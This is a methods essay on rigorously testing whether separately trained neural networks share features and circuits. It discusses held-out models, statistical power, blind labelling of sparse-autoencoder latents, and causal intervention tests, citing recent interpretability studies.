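Researchers should examine every held-out model in the same way and as thoroughly as the plan requires. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale internal structure of four small models trained from different seeds. But the researchers studied the first seed closely and the other three much less closely, and they could not explain the differences they noticed. This is a good reason to run a stricter test that defines the structures on the first seed and measures them on new ones.

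A plan also needs a rule for training runs that go wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. Two runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training loss, and a check for final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size flagged the same two. A team could register a rule like this, which excludes runs on performance alone.

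Public models also become less useful as test cases as results on them are published. Trott and *Start Making Sense(s)* both used the Pythia seeds, so anyone who has read their results has some idea of where and when attention heads form in those models. Researchers can still use the seeds to test unrelated claims, but they need fresh networks to test a new claim about similar heads.

### Predict, intervene, validate

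Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, turns these requirements into a pipeline with three stages, called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** The researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism that could turn out to be false. They register the exact test before generating the test data, then apply it blind to held-out models.
2. **Intervene.** They change the mechanism directly, for instance by editing weights or by clamping a unit (holding it at a fixed value). They include controls, vary the strength of the change to see whether the effect grows with it, and report effect sizes and confounds.
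3. **Validate.** They check whether the claim still holds under conditions unlike those in which they developed it, without adjusting any settings. This tests the explanation as well as the network, because a network can cope with new conditions while the explanation of how it works breaks down.

Bugaud tried the pipeline on the hypothesis that some dimensions of the hidden state in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, stay the same whatever the input. The blind prediction covered 300 newly trained networks and had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that the test would rank a network with the predicted property above one without it 97 percent of the time. At the cut-off Bugaud had registered, 97.8 percent of the networks the test picked out had the property (precision), and the test found 92.0 percent of the networks that had it (recall).

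In the other stages, all 393 edits to the proposed mechanism caused the expected break, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds fixed in advance, and 13 failed. This shows that the thresholds could reject a plausible idea, but testing 15 hypotheses also gave false ones more chances to pass. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one did. An AUROC of 0.97 on 300 fresh networks is much too high to be plausibly explained by luck, but a weaker result from the best of 15 hypotheses would need a correction for multiple comparisons.

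A test could predict almost perfectly which of 300 networks have a mechanism even if only 60 of them had it, so accurate prediction doesn't show that most networks have the mechanism. A universality study that uses this pipeline should also set in advance how large a share of networks must have the mechanism, and report the share it finds.

### Why this is cheap only for small networks

The recurrent networks in Bugaud's work on regular languages had at most 70 hidden units, so at most 4,900 weights linked one hidden state to the next. Small networks also take little computation to examine. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each on a task about odd and even counts. Six units form only 64 possible sets, so they could test every set on all 512 combinations of inputs and get exact answers.

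By contrast, each of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models took four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, or about 1,728 chip-hours. Training 300 of them would take more than half a million chip-hours, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of computing costs. They mention that another group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, which is about 17 times larger, but did not release them. Searching for a circuit also becomes harder in larger models. The larger models that He and colleagues examined had up to 10²⁶ possible sets of heads.

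A study can therefore give a precise answer about small models, which few people care about, or a rough answer about the large models that matter. The precise answer helps with the rough one only if results carry over from small models to large ones. Encouragingly, Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information in their models' activations developed along similar paths at every size. But they studied only small models trained with one recipe, and those models could represent the same information with different features. Small networks are probably most useful for checking that a test works before researchers use up a few expensive models on it.

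### How many passes are enough

Bugaud derives sample-size guidelines for each stage from power analysis, a calculation of how many models a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. This calculation is short for the simplest universality test, in which each held-out model passes or fails.

Suppose a share *p* of the population would pass. The chance that *n* independently drawn models all pass is *pⁿ*. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

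*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If nine out of nine models pass, the bound is 0.05^(1/9), or about 72 percent, so more than a quarter of networks in the population could still lack the feature. Raising the bound to 95 percent takes 59 passes without a failure. If some models fail, the bound is the value of *p* at which there is a 5 percent chance of at least as many passes as the study found.

| Models tested | Failures | Lower bound on the share that would pass |
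|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 37% |
| 5 | 0 | 55% |
| 9 | 0 | 72% |
| 9 | 1 | 57% |
| 9 | 2 | 45% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% |

Five passes out of five are enough to show that more than half of a population shares a feature, but three out of three are not. Eight out of ten, the illustrative rule for curve detectors, is also slightly too few, because the lower bound is 49.3 percent.

A rule that allows no failures will often reject true claims. If 90 percent of networks share a feature, nine models will all pass only 39 percent of the time. Allowing one failure raises the chance of accepting the claim to 77 percent, and eight passes out of nine are still enough to establish that most networks share the feature. Under either rule, researchers must fix the number of models in advance or use a sequential test, which remains valid whenever they stop. Work by He and colleagues uses sequential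 tests for interventions within a model.

These bounds assume that researchers can tell a pass from a fail. Researchers commonly measure a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. In a simulation of this practice, He and colleagues found that when the best circuit's true accuracy was half a percentage point below the threshold, it falsely passed 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent with 2,000.

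More prompts reduce this error, but they can't make up for a shortage of models. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly samples both the seeds and the test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average result each time. The spread of these averages reflects the uncertainty from the choice of both seeds and examples. With only one seed, the method can't estimate how much seeds differ, however many examples there are.

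### When nine models count as fewer

The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Nine new Pythia seeds of one size come close to this if the claim is about models trained with that recipe. If the claim is about language models in general, the effective number of models is smaller than nine, because the seeds share their data, code and training settings, and whatever makes one of them pass may make all of them pass.

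A standard approximation for the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two models in the sample. Nine models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about three and a half independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 fewer than two. Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can work out the worst case. Suppose a team tests three seeds from each of three developers, and seeds from the same developer always give the same result. Nine passes then amount to three, and the lower bound drops from 72 to 37 percent.

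For a broad claim, a model from a fourth developer is therefore usually more informative than a fourth seed from each of the first three. It has to be trained separately, since a fine-tuned copy of a model already in the sample adds very little. Repeated tests within a network, such as ten edits to the same one, are not independent either. Bugaud calculated the significance of the 160 transfer results with a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this kind of clustering.

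### What one counterexample does

All 30 recurrent networks in He and colleagues' study solved their task perfectly, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These results rule out the claim that three units are always enough, but they support the claim that three are enough in most such networks, because 29 passes out of 30 give a lower bound of 85 percent on the share that pass. A proper test would need new networks, since both claims were made after looking at these results.

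Small samples easily miss exceptions like this one. A team that picked nine of the 30 networks at random would have had a 70 percent chance of leaving out the one that needed four units. In that case, it would have seen nine passes and might have claimed that all networks pass, although nine passes can support only the claim that at least 72 percent do.

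## How can features be labelled and compared blind?

Researchers can match latents in two models by a similarity score without labelling them. But a claim that both models have, say, a deception feature depends on what the latents represent, so somebody has to read examples and describe them. If that person already knows which latents are supposed to match, the descriptions may agree for that reason alone, even if the team chose its held-out models and thresholds carefully.

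### How knowing the match can bias a label

A rater who sees the partner's label first may interpret the examples to fit it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but was active on the word "exposure" in any context, including photography. A rater who has just read that a latent in another model is about health risks will notice the examples about loud noise and dangerous workplaces, and will probably call the two latents a match. The rater might also call them a match if the other latent's label were "camera settings".

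Bias can also enter when researchers choose examples after finding the match. Another latent was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", so it responded to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Someone who believed its partner was a coffee latent could illustrate the match with ten passages about coffee shops and dismiss passages about coffins as noise. The choice of texts matters even if nobody picks examples by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which one coordinate of a model's activations fitted three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

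A broad label can cover two different features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on four language models at once. Two of its latents have the same label, "word-initial uppercase fragment", although the examples from one of the four models suggested "class or gourmet" for the second latent. If the two latents came from different models, anyone comparing only the labels would count them as the same feature. Common scoring methods can encourage broad labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that tests of whether a label fits known examples give high scores to slightly broad labels, while tests that generate new examples from the label penalise breadth.

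### How much a label reveals without any bias

Labels can be unreliable even when nobody hopes for a match. Ronge and colleagues found five latents in one layer whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each, they wrote ten terms that suited its label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the latent about wine and coffee. If the labels distinguished the latents, each set of terms would activate its own latent most strongly. This happened for two of the five sets, and guessing would get one right on average. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but different patterns of activity. The study collects examples from one model and doesn't estimate how common such failures are. It shows that identical labels are weak evidence of a match, since they can belong to different latents within one network.

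Labels can also make one feature look like several. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares five labels for a single latent in Pythia 160M, each written from a fresh sample of examples. One was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". If those two labels had come from different models, they would have looked like evidence against universality.

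People also find themes easily. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top examples for real coordinates and in 82 percent of those for random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of random sentences. A convincing theme is therefore not enough to show that a model learned the feature.

### A blind procedure

Particle physicists often hide their results from themselves until the analysis is final, so that they can't steer the results towards an expected value. They may add a secret number to the quantity they are measuring and remove it at the end. A universality study can use blinding too, but it needs an organiser who knows which latents are supposed to match and keeps this from the labellers and raters.

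1. **Propose the pairs.** The organiser matches latents by a score that needs no labels, fixes the list of pairs, and sets those texts aside.
2. **Draw new examples by a fixed rule.** The examples come from held-out texts and cover the full range of each latent's activity, because a latent that responds to several things can look simple if labellers see only its strongest examples.
3. **Hide the model's identity.** The organiser removes names and latent numbers and highlights whole words instead of tokens. Llama's coffee latents, for instance, were active only on the "app" in "cappuccino", and a highlight on those letters could reveal which model's tokens they were.
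4. **Label each model's latents separately.** The labellers for model A see nothing from model B, and the other way round.
5. **Mix the partner with decoys.** A rater reads the label of a latent from A and sees five sets of examples from B. One set belongs to the proposed partner and four to decoys that are active about as often and on similar topics. In half the trials, the label comes from B and the examples from A.
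6. **Add control trials.** Some use a label from an unrelated latent, to measure the real chance level. Others use a latent's own label with new examples of that latent among the options, to measure the best score that raters can realistically achieve.
7. **Lock the answers, then reveal the pairs.**

Small cues can defeat the blinding. In a common test of labels, a language model reads a label and judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are ones that activate the latent. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule which ignored the label and checked only whether the central token was highlighted reached 97.9 percent balanced accuracy, which weights correct and incorrect highlights equally, while the language models that read the labels reached 83.8 percent. The rule worked because the stored passages had the most active token at their centre. Cutting passages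 at random points removes this cue.

Researchers also have to measure the chance level. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular task in which people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it more. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information, accuracy was 60.0 percent for one model and 53.6 percent for another, instead of the expected 50 percent, because people could still work out what the unit did not respond to. Measuring accuracy against these baselines reversed the ranking of the two models.

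### A worked example

Suppose the organiser proposes 40 pairs and one rater produces these invented results.

| Trials | Partner chosen |
|---|---|
| Proposed pairs with close decoys | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Proposed pairs with random decoys | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Unrelated labels with close decoys | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| A latent's own label with close decoys | 32 of 40 (80%) |

With five options, guessing should give 20 percent, or 8 correct answers out of 40, and a rater who guesses has a 4 percent chance of getting 13 or more. But the unrelated labels gave 30 percent correct answers, so something other than the label reveals the partner. One likely cause is that the organiser chose every decoy for its resemblance to the partner, which makes the partner the most typical of the five. Against a chance level of 30 percent, the rater needs 18 correct answers to reach a similar standard of evidence,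 so 22 is still enough.

Raters scored 90 percent with random decoys but only 55 percent with close ones, which shows that much of the higher score came from recognising the topic. The 55 percent is halfway between the measured chance level and the 80 percent that raters achieve when the label and examples belong to the same latent. A plan could require, for example, at least three-quarters of that distance before the team describes the labels as transferring between models, and this study would fail that rule. Passing would show only that partners fit the labels better than the decoys do, so the plan must specify how close the decoys have to be.

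A second rater makes it possible to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of trials on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the second rater also gets 22 right, 18 of them on the same trials as the first, and the two choose the same decoy on another 8. They agree on 26 of 40 trials, or 65 percent. With five options in random order, *p*ₑ is 20 percent, so κ is 0.56.

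Both raters were wrong on 14 trials, and they chose the same decoy on eight of them. If they had picked decoys at random, they would have chosen the same one on only three or four. The agreement suggests that some decoys fit the label better than the proposed partner does, so the matching score may have led to the wrong latent. If the raters had chosen different decoys on nearly all of these trials, vague labels would be the more likely explanation.

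Agreement between annotators depends on what they are asked to judge. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. Their κ was 0.83 for whether an interpretation was good enough to pass, but 0.58 for sorting the features into categories. Annotators can also be confident without agreeing. Among the six vision models that Colin and colleagues compared, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed least.

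### What researchers have done so far

Researchers have used most of these steps, but usually to test whether people can understand a single latent or neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), a blinded annotator, who was one of the authors, scored the interpretability of 412 ranges of activity from 162 SAE latents and neurons in a small language model. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons.

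The same paper also claims universality but describes no blinding for that claim. Bricken and colleagues first used correlated activity to compare two models that differed in seed. They then argued for a deeper universality because features in earlier papers had similar descriptions. Some of these parallels are loose, such as latents for Australia and Canada that "vaguely" resemble region neurons in a model of images and text. The researchers knew what they were looking for and had thousands of latents to search, so the comparison with earlier papers is exploratory evidence.

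Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran forced-choice tests on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units from nine vision models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the idea to text and removed the labels. A rater sees four passages that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. The two researchers did the task themselves and averaged 65 percent accuracy on 56 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent. The same format could test a match directly, with three passages from a latent in one model, one from its proposed partner and one from a close decoy as the intruder.

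Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, provide a good model for control trials. They tested whether texts that failed to activate a latent resembled those that did. Annotators rated 102 items without knowing that 24 were genuine examples and 16 came from unrelated latents. They rated 96 percent of the genuine examples as closely related or indistinguishable, and none of the unrelated ones. Because the unrelated items came from random latents, this shows that the annotators were paying attention, but not that they could tell similar latents apart.

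Ognev and colleagues come closest to blind labelling across models. They report that one blind label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected latents. But training had already pushed each latent to play the same role in every model, so the result can't show that separately trained models share features without that pressure. A label can also fit a latent in all four models without distinguishing it from neighbouring latents. In a sample of 100 latents, only 10.6 percent of label-model combinations passed a strict clarity test.

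No universality study appears to have combined separate labelling, hidden model identity and close decoys, so claims based on matching descriptions are weaker than those based on correlated activity.

### Is one language model blind?

Language models now write most labels because an SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents. The same model often labels both sides of a comparison, but the labelling can still be blind in one useful sense, because it can label each latent in a fresh session without access to the partner's label, whereas a person remembers earlier items.

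The two labels are still not independent, because the same labeller brings the same blind spots and stock phrases to both. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that latents with labels about meaning failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as to a rewording in English, and the labels did not indicate this. One labeller could therefore write "violent content" for two latents even if one of them responds mainly to English text.

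Adding a second language model may not help much. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the scores of the four larger language models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, but with the human scores at 0.77 to 0.84. The gap may partly reflect noise, since the human answered far fewer questions per latent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also warn in *DECODE* that agreement between language models may come from shared biases, and they built a tool that brings human reviewers back into the process.

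Language models agreed with human judges about features much more in some studies than in others. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched human annotators on 97.3 percent of predictions about when latents would be active, although the scores based on those predictions correlated at only 0.74. In *Less is Enough* (2026), annotators confirmed 84 to 86 percent of the features that a language model had chosen as relevant to a task. But they saw only those features, so an annotator who approved everything would have confirmed 100 percent. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists judged all 723 candidates independently of the language model and accepted only 103 of the 286 features that it had kept, or 36 percent. This harder check may explain only part of the lower agreement, because the tasks also differed.

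One language model can reasonably label the features of both networks if the test uses close decoys. If the model overuses a vague phrase, that phrase will fit the decoys as well as the partner, which makes the partner harder to find and lowers the score. If researchers simply ask whether two labels agree, the same overuse raises the score. The judge's instructions can also inflate the score. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model rates the similarity of two descriptions from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as a correct match, and the prompt tells it to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5. In a universality study, that rule would count doubtful cases as matches.

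People should still rate a random sample of the trials, and blinding these raters may be practical. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of sentiment and emotion in text, hiding a language model's answers from two annotators increased their working time by about half and reduced agreement only slightly.

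## Which causal tests show that matched features do the same work?

Two features can look alike but affect their models' outputs differently. Suppose two language models each have a latent that is active on people's names. In one model the latent might affect which name is repeated, and in the other whether the next word is "he" or "she". The latents would have similar activity, and blind raters would probably describe them in the same way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between whole networks. In simulations of deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, how well one network's hidden activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had learned, not on whether the two computed the same function.

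A causal test can reveal such differences, because it changes a feature and measures what happens to the output.

### Ablating a feature and then its match

Karl Li's study of image encoders, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, is a clear example. An encoder such as DINOv2 or SigLIP cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of an encoder, then compared their latents in four steps:

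1. Pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, using the Hungarian algorithm on their decoder directions.
2. Ablate the first latent in every vector of the layer and record the change in the encoder's output, δ.
3. Go back to the original activations, ablate the matching latent instead, and record that change, δ′.
4. Compare the two changes over a set of held-out images.

The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

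where both sums run over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25.

Because the formula squares lengths, a score of 0.25 means that the difference between the two changes is half as long as the first change. If both changes are drawn as arrows from the same point, and the first has length 1, the matched change passes if its tip lands within 0.5 of the first arrow's tip. If it points in exactly the same direction, it can be 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the first. Its direction can be off by at most 30 degrees. A match whose removal changes nothing scores 1, so it fails.

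The score depends on which latent comes first. Two parallel changes with lengths of 1 and 0.5 score 0.25 if the longer one comes first, but 1 if the shorter one comes first. A study of universality should therefore require each pair to pass in both orders.

Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and tested each latent against its matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs in each of three settings.

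| Setting | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four matches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many latents per SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li froze the second SAE's decoder directions at random values, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. In two settings, Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same overall statistics as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. These controls rule out chance, but they don't include close decoys, such as each latent's second-best match.

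As a sanity check, Li tested whether matching decoder directions alone were enough to pass. Li copied each SAE and swapped the encoder parts among its latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the matched latents were active on different parts of the images.

A pair could also fail because the second SAE spreads the feature over several latents. To check this, Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents, with weights fitted on other images. Among pairs whose encoder or decoder cosine was 0.7 or lower, at most 11 in any setting passed with this replacement, so this kind of spreading explains few of the failures among weak matches.

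The differences between settings are harder to explain. The SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 had the fewest close matches. They also had 552 latents active on a typical patch, compared with 76 for the half-width SAEs at layer 11. Changes at layer 6 also pass through more of the network, which could amplify small differences. The 12 percent figure may therefore reflect how Li trained the SAEs as much as how DINOv2 represents images.

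### Which parts Li fixed in advance

Li developed the test on a fourth setting, which is excluded from the results. Before measuring the other three, Li fixed the 0.25 bound, the random-direction and random-data controls, and three comparisons. Li added the shuffled matches and the results at other bounds later. At DINOv2 layer 6, the pass rate was 7.5 percent with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3 percent with a bound of 0.5. For the half-width SAEs, it was 61.1 and 74.9 percent. Changing the bound did not change the order of the settings.

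The three comparisons had mixed outcomes:

- Matched pairs had to pass more often than control pairs by over 10 percentage points. They did in every setting, though only narrowly at DINOv2 layer 6.
- The output test had to agree with itself across two halves of the images clearly better than a cheaper rule, based only on the latents' encoder and decoder directions, agreed with it. This happened in one setting, by a margin of one pair in 2,560, and in none on a fresh set of images. Li had decided beforehand that one setting would be enough, which was lenient.
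- Latents that passed had to keep the same label in both SAEs. Li couldn't test this, because more than nine in ten latents did not correspond to any labelled type of object.

Li also devised a shortcut after seeing the results. It applies the same error formula to what the two latents add at their own layer, so the later layers don't have to run. At DINOv2 layer 6, this took about 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08. The shortcut gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But one pair looked similar at the layer, with an error of 0.178, and had an error of 0.451 at the output. This disagreement persisted on new images. The shortcut is useful for screening, but the most important pairs still need the full test.

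### From two SAEs to two models

Li used two encoders but only compared SAEs trained on the same layer of the same encoder. The results show how often an ablation carries over from one SAE to another. They don't show whether separately trained models share features, and testing that would require changing several parts of the experiment.

Researchers would have to match features by activity or through a fitted map, because raw decoder cosines are meaningless across networks. The outputs would also need common coordinates, since the formula subtracts one change in output from the other. Two language models with the same vocabulary already have them in their next-token probabilities. Two image encoders would need a shared set of class labels, or a map between their outputs that researchers fit on other images and then freeze. One model may also react more strongly to every ablation, so the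 plan should state whether to correct for this difference and should set any correction using separate inputs. As with shared latents, the pass rate between SAEs of the same network would be the benchmark for the pass rate between SAEs of different networks.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a linear map fitted from the activations of model A to those of model B. The researchers made a small change in A, used the map to carry it into B, and compared the effects on the two outputs. In four set-ups with Pythia language models, the fitted map passed every time and all 20 null maps failed. A check based on general similarity accepted 12 of the 20 null maps. One of its scores compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so it stayed the same when the researchers rotated the map at random. The test was for whole maps, but researchers could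 apply it to a single feature by using that feature's contribution as the change.

Researchers also need to compare effects one input at a time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that the effects rarely pointed in a consistent direction, especially for latents involved in operations such as copying. A copying feature might raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "river" in another, so averaging over prompts would hide most of its effect. Li's formula avoids this by subtracting one change from the other on each image before adding up the results.

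### The right answer through the wrong pathway

Many causal tests insert activity instead of removing it. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they might copy activations from a sentence about a king into one about a queen and check whether the model now predicts "he". If it does, they usually conclude that the copied activations carry gender in the model's normal operation.

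An intervention can lead to a wrong conclusion by putting the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states with three popular methods, including edits based on SAEs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, but an unusual intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

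Interventions found by optimisation were particularly prone to this. Liu and Chen tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the model's value along it changes the answer. When the model chose between "he" and "she", hidden pathways of the three types that push individual neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of successful swaps. A universality study that relied on success rates could therefore find a "gender direction" in two models even if one uses it normally and the other responds only through a pathway it never otherwise uses.

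On the gender task, two common measures of how far the inserted activations were from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen instead hold later neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. For the three types of pathway with out-of-range neurons, this check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

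A plan could count an intervention as a success only if the new answer survives this restriction, with the ranges taken from held-out prompts. It could also require researchers to first plant a hidden pathway in each model and confirm that the check detects it, because the check can fail badly when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen tested this case, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

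It is unclear how common the problem is in models without planted pathways. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. When a search in Qwen2.5-7B excluded the most obvious directions, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement showed this warning sign. The low rate for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the same measure detected at most 2.6 percent of false successes that used in-range pathways.

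### Several sets of components with the same effect

Even when an intervention works through a normal pathway, that pathway may not be the only one. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token changes the summary. Some heads open their gates unusually wide at the start of a text, and Jiang and Zhang asked whether those heads were the ones that mattered for predicting the next few tokens.

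Set A contained heads that responded specifically to the start of a text, and set B contained the heads that responded most strongly to it. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets shared only 13 of their 254 heads. The table shows how much more ablating each set raised the prediction loss just after the start of a text, in nats, than ablating equally many random heads did. A negative number means that ablating the set raised the loss less than ablating random heads.

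| Heads ablated | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All of set A | +0.81 | +1.70 |
| All of set B | +3.22 | +2.40 |
| Only in A | −1.11 | +0.82 |
| Only in B | +2.01 | −0.16 |

Someone who had tested only set A would have seen a clear effect and might have called A the circuit. Set B had at least as large an effect with almost entirely different heads. The lower rows show that, in the larger model, the heads found only in B did no more damage than random ones, so B's effect depended on the few heads it shared with A. Jiang and Zhang also measured the effect on predicting line breaks. The heads unique to A and those unique to B both mattered in only one of the resulting four comparisons. The results are good evidence that one search doesn't find everything important, but weaker evidence that two separate circuits can each perform the task.

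A plan should therefore name two search methods and apply both to every model. The researchers would then separately ablate the heads found by both methods, those found only by the first, and those found only by the second.

The plan also has to specify where in each model to intervene. In both Mamba-2 models, changing the gate signal that Jiang and Zhang had used to choose the heads in set A altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, but suppressing those heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Two teams that ablated the same heads at different points could reach opposite conclusions about whether those heads matter.

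These problems affect how researchers should word their claims. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), one assumption behind activation patching is that the chosen components cover every causal pathway. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. A common example was calling a set of components "the" circuit after showing only that intervening on it changed the output.

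### How strong should the intervention be?

When researchers insert activity, they must also choose how much. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that this choice can change the result of a comparison. They used pairs of sentences, one calling for "is" and the other for "are". For a fixed group of latents, they calculated the difference in activity between the two sentences and added the corresponding vector to the model's activations. They counted a transfer if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb.

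Researchers can calculate how active each latent is in more than one way, even with the same SAE. Zhang and colleagues compared the SAE's own encoder with a method that refits the activities to reconstruct the input more closely. The two methods gave vectors of different lengths, so the researchers rescaled the refitted vector before comparing the effects.

On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the encoder's vector produced 175 transfers. When the two vectors had the same total length, the refitted vector failed to produce 11 of these transfers and produced one on another input. When Zhang and colleagues instead matched how far the vectors shifted the model's whole next-token distribution, the two vectors led to the same decision on every input. On a task about "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement, although that comparison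 had only 24 inputs.

Matching by the output also makes agreement easier to reach because it uses the model's response to the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. For a universality study, researchers could choose the intervention strength on one set of prompts and test it on another. Vector length is a poor basis for comparing two models, since the same length may be large for one and small for the other.

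A plan should therefore specify which quantity the researchers will match, the range of strengths they will try and how they will handle inputs that no strength in that range can match. In one of their gender comparisons, Zhang and colleagues could match only 16 of 40 inputs within the planned range. When they later widened the search for comparisons like this one, the newly matched inputs generally showed more disagreement than the original ones, so leaving out the unmatched inputs would have overstated the agreement. Li avoided choosing a strength by using ablation, which removes exactly what the latent contributes.

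### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Causal tests check whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A component is specific if it affects this behaviour more than it affects other behaviours. The table gives a possible pass condition for each property. The numbers are illustrative, and a team would set its own for its task.

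| Property | Pass condition, which must hold in both models |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating the feature lowers accuracy on the target task by at least 20 points more than ablating a control feature that is equally active |
| Sufficiency | Inserting only the feature's activity into a prompt that lacks it produces the target answer at least 80 percent of the time |
| Specificity | Ablating the feature lowers accuracy on the target task at least three times as much as on any other task in a fixed list |

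A feature can be sufficient without being necessary because the model may have another way to produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues therefore support testing for both, by restoring a component in a corrupted run and by corrupting it in a normal one.

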